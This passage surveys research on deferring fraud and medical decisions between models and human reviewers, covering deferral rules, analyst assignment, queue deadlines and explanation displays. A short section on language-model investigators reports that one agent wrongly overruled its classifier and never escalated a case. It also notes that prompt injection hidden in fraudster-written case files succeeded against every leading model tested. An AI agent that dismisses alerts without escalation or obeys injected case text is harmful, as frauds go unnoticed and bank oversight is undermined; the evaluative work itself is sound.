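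Standard learning to defer is also hard to train because it needs the expert's decision on every training case, and fraud analysts normally see only the small share of payments that the current system sends them. A model of their accuracy built on those payments may not be accurate for the rest. Leitão and colleagues conclude that a company can't use the method to improve an existing deferral system, since that system has determined which cases have human decisions. Most of the analysts' refusals also go unchecked because of selective labels.

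Alves and colleagues instead train the parts separately. The classifier learns from all the labelled cases, and a second model learns from past reviews how likely a reviewer is to be right on a given case. The second model needs only one reviewer's decision for each past case. The system then compares the two models' estimates, taking the costs of errors into account. The researchers show that, with enough data, separate training leads to the same optimal rule as joint training. Separate training loses the advantage that joint training has when the classifier is limited, but its classifier can still decide cases when no reviewer is available.

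More recent research gives further reasons to keep the classifier unchanged, though it doesn't settle the matter for every setting. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that retraining an existing predictor is often too slow or expensive, and proves guarantees for learning only the deferral rule. *When More Experts Hurt* describes how adding a review cost to joint training flattens the probabilities the classifier learns, which makes it more likely to confuse the best label with a competing one. Researchers have since developed corrections for this.

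By contrast, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) reports that the parts can make better estimates when they share some internal features. However, its analysis assumes that human answers are available for the training cases and that reviewers remain available and behave consistently. Those assumptions rarely hold for a fraud team, so separate training seems the safer default.

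### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

A deferral rule based on last year's error rates can go wrong within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so their false alarm rate rose by about 11 percentage points. If the better reviewer's false alarm rate in the worked example, f, rose by that much, from 5% to 16%, the review band would shrink from 4.2–34.7% to about 7.1–31.6%.

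Mou and colleagues give the rejector a record of the expert's recent performance, so that it can defer less when the expert is tiring and more when they have recovered. Their method outperformed ordinary learning to defer on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech, though with simulated experts. It requires fairly prompt feedback on whether the expert was right. Since fraud outcomes are late or missing, a bank might have to estimate the expert's current performance from test cases with known answers or from the length of the shift.

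The choice of cases can change how well people judge them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that deferral systems trained on unbalanced data send people a disproportionate share of cases from the rare class. In one set of chest X-rays, 3.21% of the training images showed the rare condition, a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

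The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred pictures of galaxies as smooth or not. Some participants saw an even mix, while others saw mostly one type. Those with a heavily unbalanced set were less accurate on the more common type, whichever type that was, probably because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers.

In a review band with 15% fraud, the same effect would make analysts decline more legitimate payments. Experienced analysts know that most of the payments they see are legitimate, so they may be less prone to it than volunteers sorting galaxies. Still, a team that changes its thresholds should remeasure m and f, because the old values came from a different mix of cases.

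### CoDoC: finding where clinicians do better

Regulations or the manufacturer's rights often prevent hospitals from retraining a diagnostic AI. For this situation, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, built CoDoC, a small deferral model that works on top of a finished AI and uses only the AI's score. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, list the three pieces of data it needs for each past patient: the AI's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease.

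From these records, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, separately for sick and healthy patients. The hospital chooses how heavily to weigh missed disease against false alarms. CoDoC then defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better under that weighting, usually in the middle of the scale. Because few patients in a screening programme are sick, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing helped when fewer than about 1,000 past cases were available, but made almost no difference with large datasets.

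The main test used records of 25,856 women from British breast screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third opinion may settle the result. When CoDoC chose between the AI and this process, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, and sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, did not fall. The number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and Cemgil report a 25% reduction in false positives, although these specificities correspond to about 20%.

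A different setting raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%. The researchers counted the lower specificity as no worse because they had allowed a margin of five percentage points. In a screening programme, the drop would mean about ten more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women.

For tuberculosis, CoDoC chose between radiologists and one of five commercial AI systems for reading chest X-rays from Bangladesh. All five systems were better than the radiologists overall, yet deferral still improved three of them. With one, specificity rose from 62.7% to 67.7% without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. A reviewer who is worse on average can therefore still be useful if they are better than the AI in some range of scores.

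Deferral brought no significant gain for the two strongest systems. To test whether a better rule might have helped, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate score ranges and trained it on the test data itself, which gives an unrealistically favourable result. Even then, there was almost no gain. Rules that use other information about the patient might do better, but for these two systems, sending radiologists the cases with uncertain scores would mostly have wasted their time.

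All of these results come from simulations on past records. The clinicians had assessed the ordinary mix of patients, and the galaxy experiment suggests that they might perform differently if they saw only the cases an AI referred to them.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a Swedish trial, MASAI, that tested a more cautious arrangement on real patients. The trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

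The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas for scores of 8 and above. They had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI never cleared a woman on its own, so its score determined only how much attention she got from radiologists.

The rule assigns second readings to the mammograms where they are most likely to matter. In earlier studies of the same software, the tenth of mammograms with the highest scores included 87–90% of the cancers found at screening. A mammogram with a score of 10 was thus roughly 60 to 80 times as likely to show such a cancer as one with a lower score, while a second reading costs about the same for either.

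In the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 versus 83,231). They found 244 cancers with AI support and 203 without it, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in the full trial, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it.

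The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These are a good test of a deferral rule because they include the cancers that the readers missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, among nearly 106,000 women. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI arrangement met that standard, though the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

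This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but the trial tested the image marks, the scores and the rule for assigning readings together. The extra detection may have come from the marks or from showing radiologists the score, and the saving in readings may have come from the rule. Most of the radiologists were also experienced, and all worked at one centre with one type of mammography machine.

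Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients. Of the 41 additional cancers in the interim analysis, 22 were in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

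## Limited reviewers, deadlines and waiting cases

A deferral rule that considers each payment separately assumes that a reviewer is available. At OCBC, a bank in Singapore, a model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week for signs of money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money), but analysts can investigate only about 100. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, explain that the bank raises alerts only for scores above 0.8 because a lower threshold would produce more alerts than the analysts could handle. In tests on past cases that analysts had reviewed, about one in five mules scored below the threshold. The true share could be higher, since analysts rarely investigate low-scoring accounts.

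*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates how many analysts would be needed to review fraud alerts, assuming 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift. On a hypothetical but plausible volume of payments, a machine-learning model would raise about 255 alerts a day, enough work for 14 analysts, while a set of fixed rules would raise about 533,000 and require nearly 30,000 analysts. A real team faced with that many alerts would check an arbitrary fraction of them and ignore the rest.

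When time is short, reviewing one case means losing the savings from reviewing another. For the illustrative merchant, a missed fraud costs $200, a false decline $40 and a review $4, and the better reviewer is worth using at fraud risks between 4.2% and 34.7%. If the queue is full and the least useful review in it would save $10, adding another case effectively costs $14. With a review cost of $14, the same formulas give a narrower band, from 11.3% to 24.5%. Economists call the extra $10 a shadow price. It rises in a busy week and falls to zero when analysts are idle, so the best thresholds change with the workload even if the payments stay the same.

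### Why the best analyst shouldn't get every case

With several analysts, the rule for a single case breaks down in another way. If one analyst is more accurate than the model and all their colleagues on every kind of payment, the rule sends that analyst everything. An obvious repair is to go through the cases in order and give each one to the best analyst who still has time. This can also waste the best analyst's time, as a small example shows. Suppose two analysts can each take one more payment today, and their chances of judging the payments correctly are:

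| | Payment 1 | Payment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 95% | 90% |
| Analyst B | 90% | 60% |

If the system assigns payments in order, payment 1 goes to A and payment 2 goes to B, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the assignments raises the expected number to 1.80. A is better at both payments, but the advantage is much larger on payment 2, so A should take that one. To find the better assignment, the system has to consider both payments before assigning either.

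### DeCCaF: assigning a whole batch

Alves and colleagues built a method for this called DeCCaF, short for deferral under cost and capacity constraints. It has three parts:

1. A fraud model estimates how likely each case is to be fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates how likely a particular analyst is to judge a particular case correctly. Its inputs are the data on the case and the analyst's identity, along with the risk score if analysts see it. Because identity is an input, each past case needs only one analyst's opinion, and the model can apply what it learns from one analyst to the others.
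3. For each batch, such as a day's alerts, a solver chooses between approving each case automatically, refusing it automatically and giving it to one of the analysts.

Let P(i, a) be the estimated chance that case i gets the right decision under option a. For automatic refusal this is the fraud probability, and for automatic approval it is one minus that. Let A(i, a) be 1 if the solver picks option a for case i and 0 otherwise. The solver then looks for the choices that

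maximise Σᵢ Σₐ P(i, a) × A(i, a)

under two conditions: every case gets exactly one option, and every analyst gets exactly as many cases as their capacity allows. (The paper prints the formula with "arg min", but its text describes maximising the chance of correct decisions.) A variant treats capacity as an upper limit. The researchers used a general-purpose solver from Google and gained nothing significant by letting it run for more than 60 seconds.

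The system uses analysts' capacities only in this last step, so a manager can set a sick analyst's capacity to zero without retraining either model. Earlier methods that discourage deferral with a fixed penalty for each expert are less suited to a team whose shifts change daily.

Both models weight each training case by the cost of getting it wrong. This leads to the lowest-cost choice for a single case, but it is not quite right for a batch. The weighted scores are still proportions between 0 and 1, so the solver counts a given improvement equally however much is at stake in the case. If a false alarm costs 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, an alert with a 30% chance of fraud has more than three times as much at stake as one with a 5% chance. Multiplying each case's scores by its expected stakes before adding them up would fix this.

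### What the test showed

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged the frauds it caught, along with either 5% or 15% of the legitimate applications. The researchers combined the two alert rates with three cost ratios to make six scenarios, each with its own team of nine simulated analysts. DeCCaF had about 2,900 past decisions by each analyst to learn from. The table gives the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1.

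| Legitimate cases flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Random assignment | Best analyst with time left | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The researchers report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. This is probably relative to the existing method in the fourth column, which trains a separate model for each analyst, because the rounded figures in the table give a reduction of about 8.8% against that method and 12.6% against random assignment. DeCCaF was clearly better than the existing method in five of the six scenarios. In the first row's scenario, it was not reliably better than random assignment.

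In the two scenarios with the lowest penalty for false alarms, the second model did worse than chance at ranking how likely the analysts were to be right. DeCCaF still did well in one of them, probably because it identified which cases to leave to the fraud model.

The main limitation is that the analysts were simulated. The researchers made each analyst's errors depend on the details of the case, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate, but they also made sure that every analyst cost less on average than refusing all the alerts. The experiment therefore can't show whether a real team is worth having, but it does test whether matching cases to people helps once a team is in place. It also forced the fraud model to take only about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst, whereas real software could take any number.

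A company that adopted such a system would also have to change how it judges its staff. The solver may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate would then rise while their colleagues' fell. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. That would allow fair comparisons and supply better data for the model of the analysts.

### When random assignment wins

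The same group had already published *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), a dataset for testing assignment methods. It simulates 50 fraud analysts and records what each would decide on every case, which no real bank could afford to collect. Some analysts mostly follow the model's score, some rely on only a few details, and some wrongly reject older applicants more often. The dataset also includes 300 scenarios that limit each analyst's workload per batch, with up to half of the team absent.

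In its first results, with all 50 analysts in the pool, random assignment led to a lower total cost of errors than a solver that used estimates of each analyst's skill. The cost was 918 for the model alone, about 778 with the solver and about 755 with random assignment, which did better than the solver in all 16 settings. The researchers suggest that the training data included too few frauds to estimate which analysts would miss them. The solver did better than random assignment when the pool contained only analysts with simple habits. For analysts biased against older applicants, for instance, it cut the cost from 712 to 682 in one setting.

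DeCCaF later succeeded with nine analysts, but a larger team leaves fewer past decisions from which to estimate each person's skill. A bank should therefore run random assignment alongside any skill-based system for a while, since random assignment takes no work to set up and may work better.

FiFAR also shows that waiting for a bigger batch may bring little benefit. The solver has more room to improve the matching in a batch of 5,000 cases than in one of 250, but with the full pool, the larger batches reduced its average cost by less than 1%. A team can assign cases in small groups and get to them sooner.

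### Language-model agents as first investigators

Banks can also have a language-model agent investigate alerts before a person does, so that the same team can handle more of them. Nasdaq Verafin (2026), which sells such agents to banks, advertises that they can reduce the alerts needing human review by 40% or more. In the Rwandan example, a 40% reduction would cut the team from 14 analysts to eight or nine. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that the company also plans to let its agents close false alerts on their own, with each bank choosing how much human oversight to keep.

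How much time an agent saves depends on whether it has the authority to close alerts. At OCBC, a language model writes a note on each alert in about 5.7 seconds, and an analyst still decides the case. The notes make each review easier but don't reduce the number of reviews. An agent that closes alerts does reduce that number, but nobody will notice the frauds it dismisses unless the bank sends analysts a random sample of closed alerts.

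*FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging test of an agent's verdicts. One agent plans each step of a credit-card investigation, another writes code to search the transaction records, and a third interprets the resulting charts. For example, if a payment took place 500 miles from the cardholder's home, the system might map the past week's purchases to see whether the cardholder was travelling. Another agent then gives a verdict based on the final report.

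The researchers used this system on the 1,500 payments closest to a fraud detector's threshold, out of about half a million. On two synthetic datasets, this raised the detector's F1 score by 8.7–8.8%. F1 combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The share of frauds caught rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% on the other. No human analysts took part, so the test can't show whether the agents would have matched them. Each investigation used more than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

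Sharma's agent, by contrast, did worse than a simple threshold. It changed the classifier's decision in eight cases, six of them wrongly. Each time, it overruled a score above 0.5 because the payment looked more like a known legitimate one than a known fraud. It could have passed any of the 60 cases to a person but never did.

The two studies used different models and data, but the tools may also explain some of the difference. Shuster and colleagues' agents could look for new facts in the cardholder's history, while Sharma's agent had a fixed set of lookups, some of which repeated information the classifier already had. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a study of money-laundering alerts, is consistent with this explanation. A language model given only the alert had an F1 score of 0.41, worse than conventional machine learning. A full system that retrieved evidence and checked its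 conclusions reached 0.62, compared with 0.56 for a model based on the network of transactions.

Asking an agent to check its own work may not help. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which covers cybersecurity alerts, found that review within the same chain of reasoning introduced more wrong verdicts than it corrected. The paper therefore proposes a system in which one agent forms a theory, another reviews it, and ordinary software retrieves the evidence.

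It is harder to judge whether agents are fast and cheap enough. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud work and found none that clearly reported time per decision, dollar cost or calibration. Gabani also warns that case files can contain text written by the fraudster. In a public competition that the survey cites, all 13 leading models were vulnerable to instructions hidden in such material, and attacks succeeded in 0.5–8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. Those rates are high enough for a fraudster who can try hundreds of times. An agent that can close alerts is a more attractive target than one that only writes notes, so it seems sensible to let agents escalate freely and to restrict what they can dismiss.

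### What happens to the payment meanwhile

Queues grow quickly as a team approaches full capacity. In the simplest textbook model, with one analyst and cases arriving at random, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time the analyst is busy. If a review takes ten minutes, a new case waits 40 minutes on average when the analyst is busy 80% of the time, and over three hours at 95%. A team with no idle time on ordinary days will miss deadlines when more cases arrive.

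While a payment waits for review, the company can let it through and watch it, hold it, or decline it and invite the customer to try again. Letting it through makes sense if a reviewer can still undo most of the damage. For example, a merchant selling headphones can accept a card payment but keep the parcel in the warehouse until an analyst has checked the order. The customer will notice a delay only if the review takes longer than packing the order.

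A bank transfer is different because the recipient may move the money on within minutes. Let s be the share of the loss that the company can still prevent or recover if a reviewer spots the fraud after approval, and d the cost of making an honest customer wait. As before, p is the probability of fraud, L is the loss from a missed fraud, and m is the share of frauds that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer is equally accurate either way, a hold is cheaper than approving first and reviewing later when:

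p(1 − m)(1 − s)L > (1 − p)d

Suppose p is 10%, L is $200, m is 30% and d is $3. For the parcel in the warehouse, s is 1 and the left side is zero, so there is no reason to hold the payment. If the bank could recover only a tenth of a transfer, the left side is $12.60 and the right side is $2.70, so the bank should hold the transfer.

Declining a payment and inviting the customer to retry clears the queue immediately. This works best if the second attempt brings new information, such as a code from the customer's phone. If the customer only re-enters the same card details, the company learns very little, some honest customers will leave, and a thief can try a smaller amount. A hold also gives the company a chance to ask the customer about the payment.

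The company needs to decide in advance what happens to a case that nobody has reviewed by the deadline, since leaving a payment on hold indefinitely amounts to refusing it. A reasonable default is whichever outcome would have the lower expected cost if there were no reviewer. At the illustrative costs, this means releasing a payment if its fraud risk is below 16.7% and refusing it otherwise.

A single default for the whole queue works less well. If every payment still waiting at the deadline goes through, fraudsters can flood the queue or submit payments at night, when few analysts are working. If every such payment is blocked, honest customers' payments fail because the team is understaffed. Either way, a payment that times out is decided automatically, and a company that counts it as "sent for human review" overstates how much its staff review.

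### Legal limits on delay

Legal limits on how long a bank may wait vary widely. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, an instant transfer in euros must reach the recipient within ten seconds of the order. Banks in the euro area have had to offer such transfers since October 2025. An analyst can't review a case in ten seconds, so software has to decide whether to execute or reject the transfer. People can only set the thresholds or help afterwards.

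New EU rules will put more weight on that automated decision. The planned Payment Services Regulation requires real-time monitoring of instant transfers and links customers' refunds to failures in that monitoring, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, notes that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its first-reading position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. The European Parliament must also adopt the text before publication, according to the law firm William Fry. The news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports that the measures will then take effect in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, so banks have until at least the spring of 2028 to comply.

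In the UK, a payment must normally reach the recipient's account by the end of the next business day after the order, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* have given the payer's bank more time if, by the end of that next business day, it establishes reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank may then delay the payment only for as long as it needs to make enquiries, and never beyond the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order.

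For an order that arrives on a Monday in an ordinary week, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds and until the end of Friday to decide. By the end of Tuesday it must also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful. The bank is liable for any charges or interest the customer owes because of the delay, even if it never makes the payment.

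This creates two deadlines for the review team, and the first is easier to miss. A suspicious payment that isn't opened until Wednesday no longer qualifies for the longer hold, however strong the evidence. The regulations don't specify whether a high risk score alone counts as reasonable grounds, so a cautious bank would have someone look at the case before Tuesday evening. They also set no default for Friday, so the bank must decide whether to pay or refuse if its enquiries are inconclusive.

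The UK power covers only sterling transfers within the country and excludes payments that the recipient initiates. It therefore doesn't cover a card purchase from an online shop, and the merchant has to rely on delaying the goods.

### When the person has only seconds

Automated driving has the same problem with a much tighter deadline, and regulators have specified the default in detail. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. When the system reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a transition demand, a warning to the driver to take over. The warning must intensify within four seconds. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

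The ten seconds don't apply to every emergency. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately, and if a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve by itself. Similarly, in instant payments, software must act alone if a person couldn't respond before the harm occurred.

Measured takeover times suggest that ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not all. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or tablet and faster in urgent situations. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 people in a simulator, where they were asked to take over when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 for drivers who had been reading, but the slowest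 took more than 25.

Drivers can also grab the wheel before they understand the traffic, so these figures probably overstate how quickly they are ready to drive. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now permits, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Even the fallback has risks, because a car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash. Similarly, a bank's hold on a payment may stop a theft, but it may also make an honest customer miss the deadline for buying a house.

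## What the reviewer is shown

A reviewer who gets to a case in time still has to notice when the model is wrong, and the screen can make this easier or harder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. For example, a fraud analyst might approve a suspicious order because its score is low, or refuse an ordinary one because its score is high. People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. A useful display helps reviewers dispute the model when it is wrong, because making them more trusting or more sceptical of it in every case reduces one error but increases the other.

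Counting how often people follow wrong advice overstates automation bias, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. In a stricter test, people give their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, and researchers count the correct judgments they then abandon. By this measure, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues found an automation bias rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts estimating the percentage of tumour cells in samples (*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, 2024). Time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent, and the AI's advice still improved the experts' estimates overall.

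### Seven screens for three fraud analysts

The most realistic test in fraud detection is the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues at the online merchant with the 500–617 review band. The participants were three professional analysts, the only ones available for this work. They judged real past orders from the band, at its usual fraud rate of 15%. The researchers tried seven versions of the screen on 500 orders each:

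- the order's data alone
- the data and the model's risk score
- the data, the score and an explanation of the score, in three versions made by the standard methods TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME
- the data, the score and a fake explanation, in two versions, one listing real features picked at random and the other listing irrelevant details, such as whether the amount contained a 4

Each explanation listed six features, coloured red if they pushed the score towards fraud and green if they pushed it away. TreeInterpreter traces an order's path through each decision tree and adds up how much each feature changes the prediction along the way. TreeSHAP averages a feature's effect over the possible combinations of the other features. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the order and fits a simple formula to the model's scores for them. All three describe how the model reached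 its score but don't show whether the score is right.

The researchers measured the result mainly in money, as the share of possible revenue that the merchant lost through wrong decisions:

loss = (3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of honest orders refused) / (4 × value of all honest orders)

The 3 and 0.8 are the error costs already described, and the 4 adds expected future business to the value of the sale.

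| Screen | Revenue lost | Mean time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest orders refused | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
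| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

Showing the score made the analysts much faster, by 28 seconds an order, and significantly more accurate. The times include ten minutes for every escalation, and the researchers counted all escalated cases as correct. Without those ten minutes, the analysts spent about 44 seconds on an order when they saw only the data and 38 seconds when they also saw the score. So about four-fifths of the time saved came from escalating less, and the rest from quicker decisions.

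The gain in accuracy did not significantly reduce the money lost. With the score, the analysts refused fewer honest customers but still missed half of the frauds, and a missed fraud costs more than a refused customer. The researchers tried a range of other cost weights, and none produced a significant difference between the screens.

Another reason accuracy is a poor guide here is that someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any of the seven screens. If all orders were the same size, approving them all would lose about 13% of the possible revenue. The LIME screen had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss.

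The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions on any measure. They slowed the analysts down, by 16 seconds with TreeSHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter, and made them more confident. The analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with the genuine explanations. They noticed that the fake explanations were bad and rated the information on those screens worse than the data alone, even though the screens included the same data. Their decisions with the fake explanations were about as good as with the genuine ones.

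The share of frauds caught was about ten percentage points lower with genuine explanations than with the score alone. Each screen had only about 75 frauds, too few to tell whether the difference was due to chance, so the experiment can't rule out that explanations do harm.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relies on the same signals as the analysts, so its explanations mostly point to things the analysts would have checked anyway. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for reasons they could easily verify against the order's data, and for a record of how accurate an explanation had been on past orders. One wanted all the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling.

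The experiment had only three participants, so the results may not hold for other teams. The order of the screens is a bigger problem. Everyone worked first with the data alone, then with the score, then with the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the fake ones. Some of the speed credited to the score could therefore come from practice. The analysts may also have learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the fake ones, which would make the fake ones look less harmful than they are. The analysts received no feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can learn to use explanations well over several months.

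### Why an earlier experiment pointed the other way

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had already tested the same analysts, model and explanation methods in *How can I choose an explainer?* They too found that the score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy results were nearly the opposite. The analysts were most accurate with the data alone. They were right only about half the time when they also saw the score, and adding an explanation restored much of the lost accuracy.

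The main difference was the mix of orders. Jesus and colleagues selected orders so that half were fraudulent, and judged decisions by plain accuracy. In a real review band, honest orders outnumber frauds by nearly six to one, so accuracy depends much more on how analysts treat honest customers. The last column below applies the error rates from the 2021 experiment to a band with 15% fraud.

| Screen | Accuracy with 50% fraud (measured) | Accuracy with 15% fraud (calculated) |
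|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% |

Data alone falls from first place to fourth, although no analyst behaved differently. The score without an explanation still comes last, so the analysts must have used it differently in the two experiments, unless the result was chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect mostly honest orders may perform worse when half are fraudulent. The score could also have contributed. If it was calibrated for normal work, about half the orders with a stated risk of 15% would have been fraudulent in the altered sample, and an analyst who trusted the score would have approved too many fraudulent orders.

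These differences could well be due to chance, too. The analysts saw only 200 orders with each of the first two screens. If the score had no effect, a drop in accuracy as large as the one after adding it would still occur about 8% of the time. The improvement from adding explanations to the score was not statistically significant. The later experiment deserves more weight because it used more orders and a realistic mix.

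The 2021 experiment also shows how much an explanation depends on the method that produced it. For the same order, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features on average, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. One feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations, too often for an analyst to use it to tell a good score from a bad one.

### Reasons that give a mistake away

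Explanations have worked better in lending. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which loan evaluators worked with an algorithm. In the four conditions, evaluators saw either limited or rich information about the applicant, with or without the algorithm's reasons. The evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the gain varied between conditions.

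In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, a 2026 ASU News interview, Lu explained that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from the few cases where evaluators corrected it. Seeing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but made their disagreements more likely to be right. It did so by exposing what the researchers call self-contradiction, where the factors the algorithm highlights don't fit together. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant even though most of the factors it lists favour the applicant.

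Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm because they weighed applications differently, but this did not improve decisions, and too much of it made them worse. The successful corrections mainly helped good borrowers whom the lender would otherwise have refused, without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. Lu and Zhang report a similar benefit at an Asian microloan company in *1 + 1 > 2?*, where evaluators did much better when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias.

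One likely reason for the contrast with fraud review is that a loan recommendation can be made with high confidence and still be wrong, and contradictory reasons then reveal the mistake. Orders in a fraud review band have middling scores, so a mix of red and green features is normal and reveals little. If this is right, explanations would help staff who check a sample of automatic refusals more than those who work through the review band.

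A simpler display lists what the model took into account. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues on forecasting product demand. People tended to take the same weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. Suppose a fraud model puts an order's risk at 20% and the analyst puts it at 80%. An analyst who always weights the two equally would settle on 50%, whether the 80% came from a revealing phone call to the customer or from a vague hunch. They should stay close to 80% after the phone call and move close to 20% after the hunch.

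Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced this habit. A fraud screen could similarly show that the score already reflects the new delivery address but not the customer's emails, so the analyst would know not to count the address twice.

Fluent explanations from a language model are not necessarily better than a bare prediction. Digital Health Insights reports a study in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy improved by 17.7% with such explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone. The difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, whereas the fraud analysts became more confident without making better decisions.

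### Learning to read the AI's confidence

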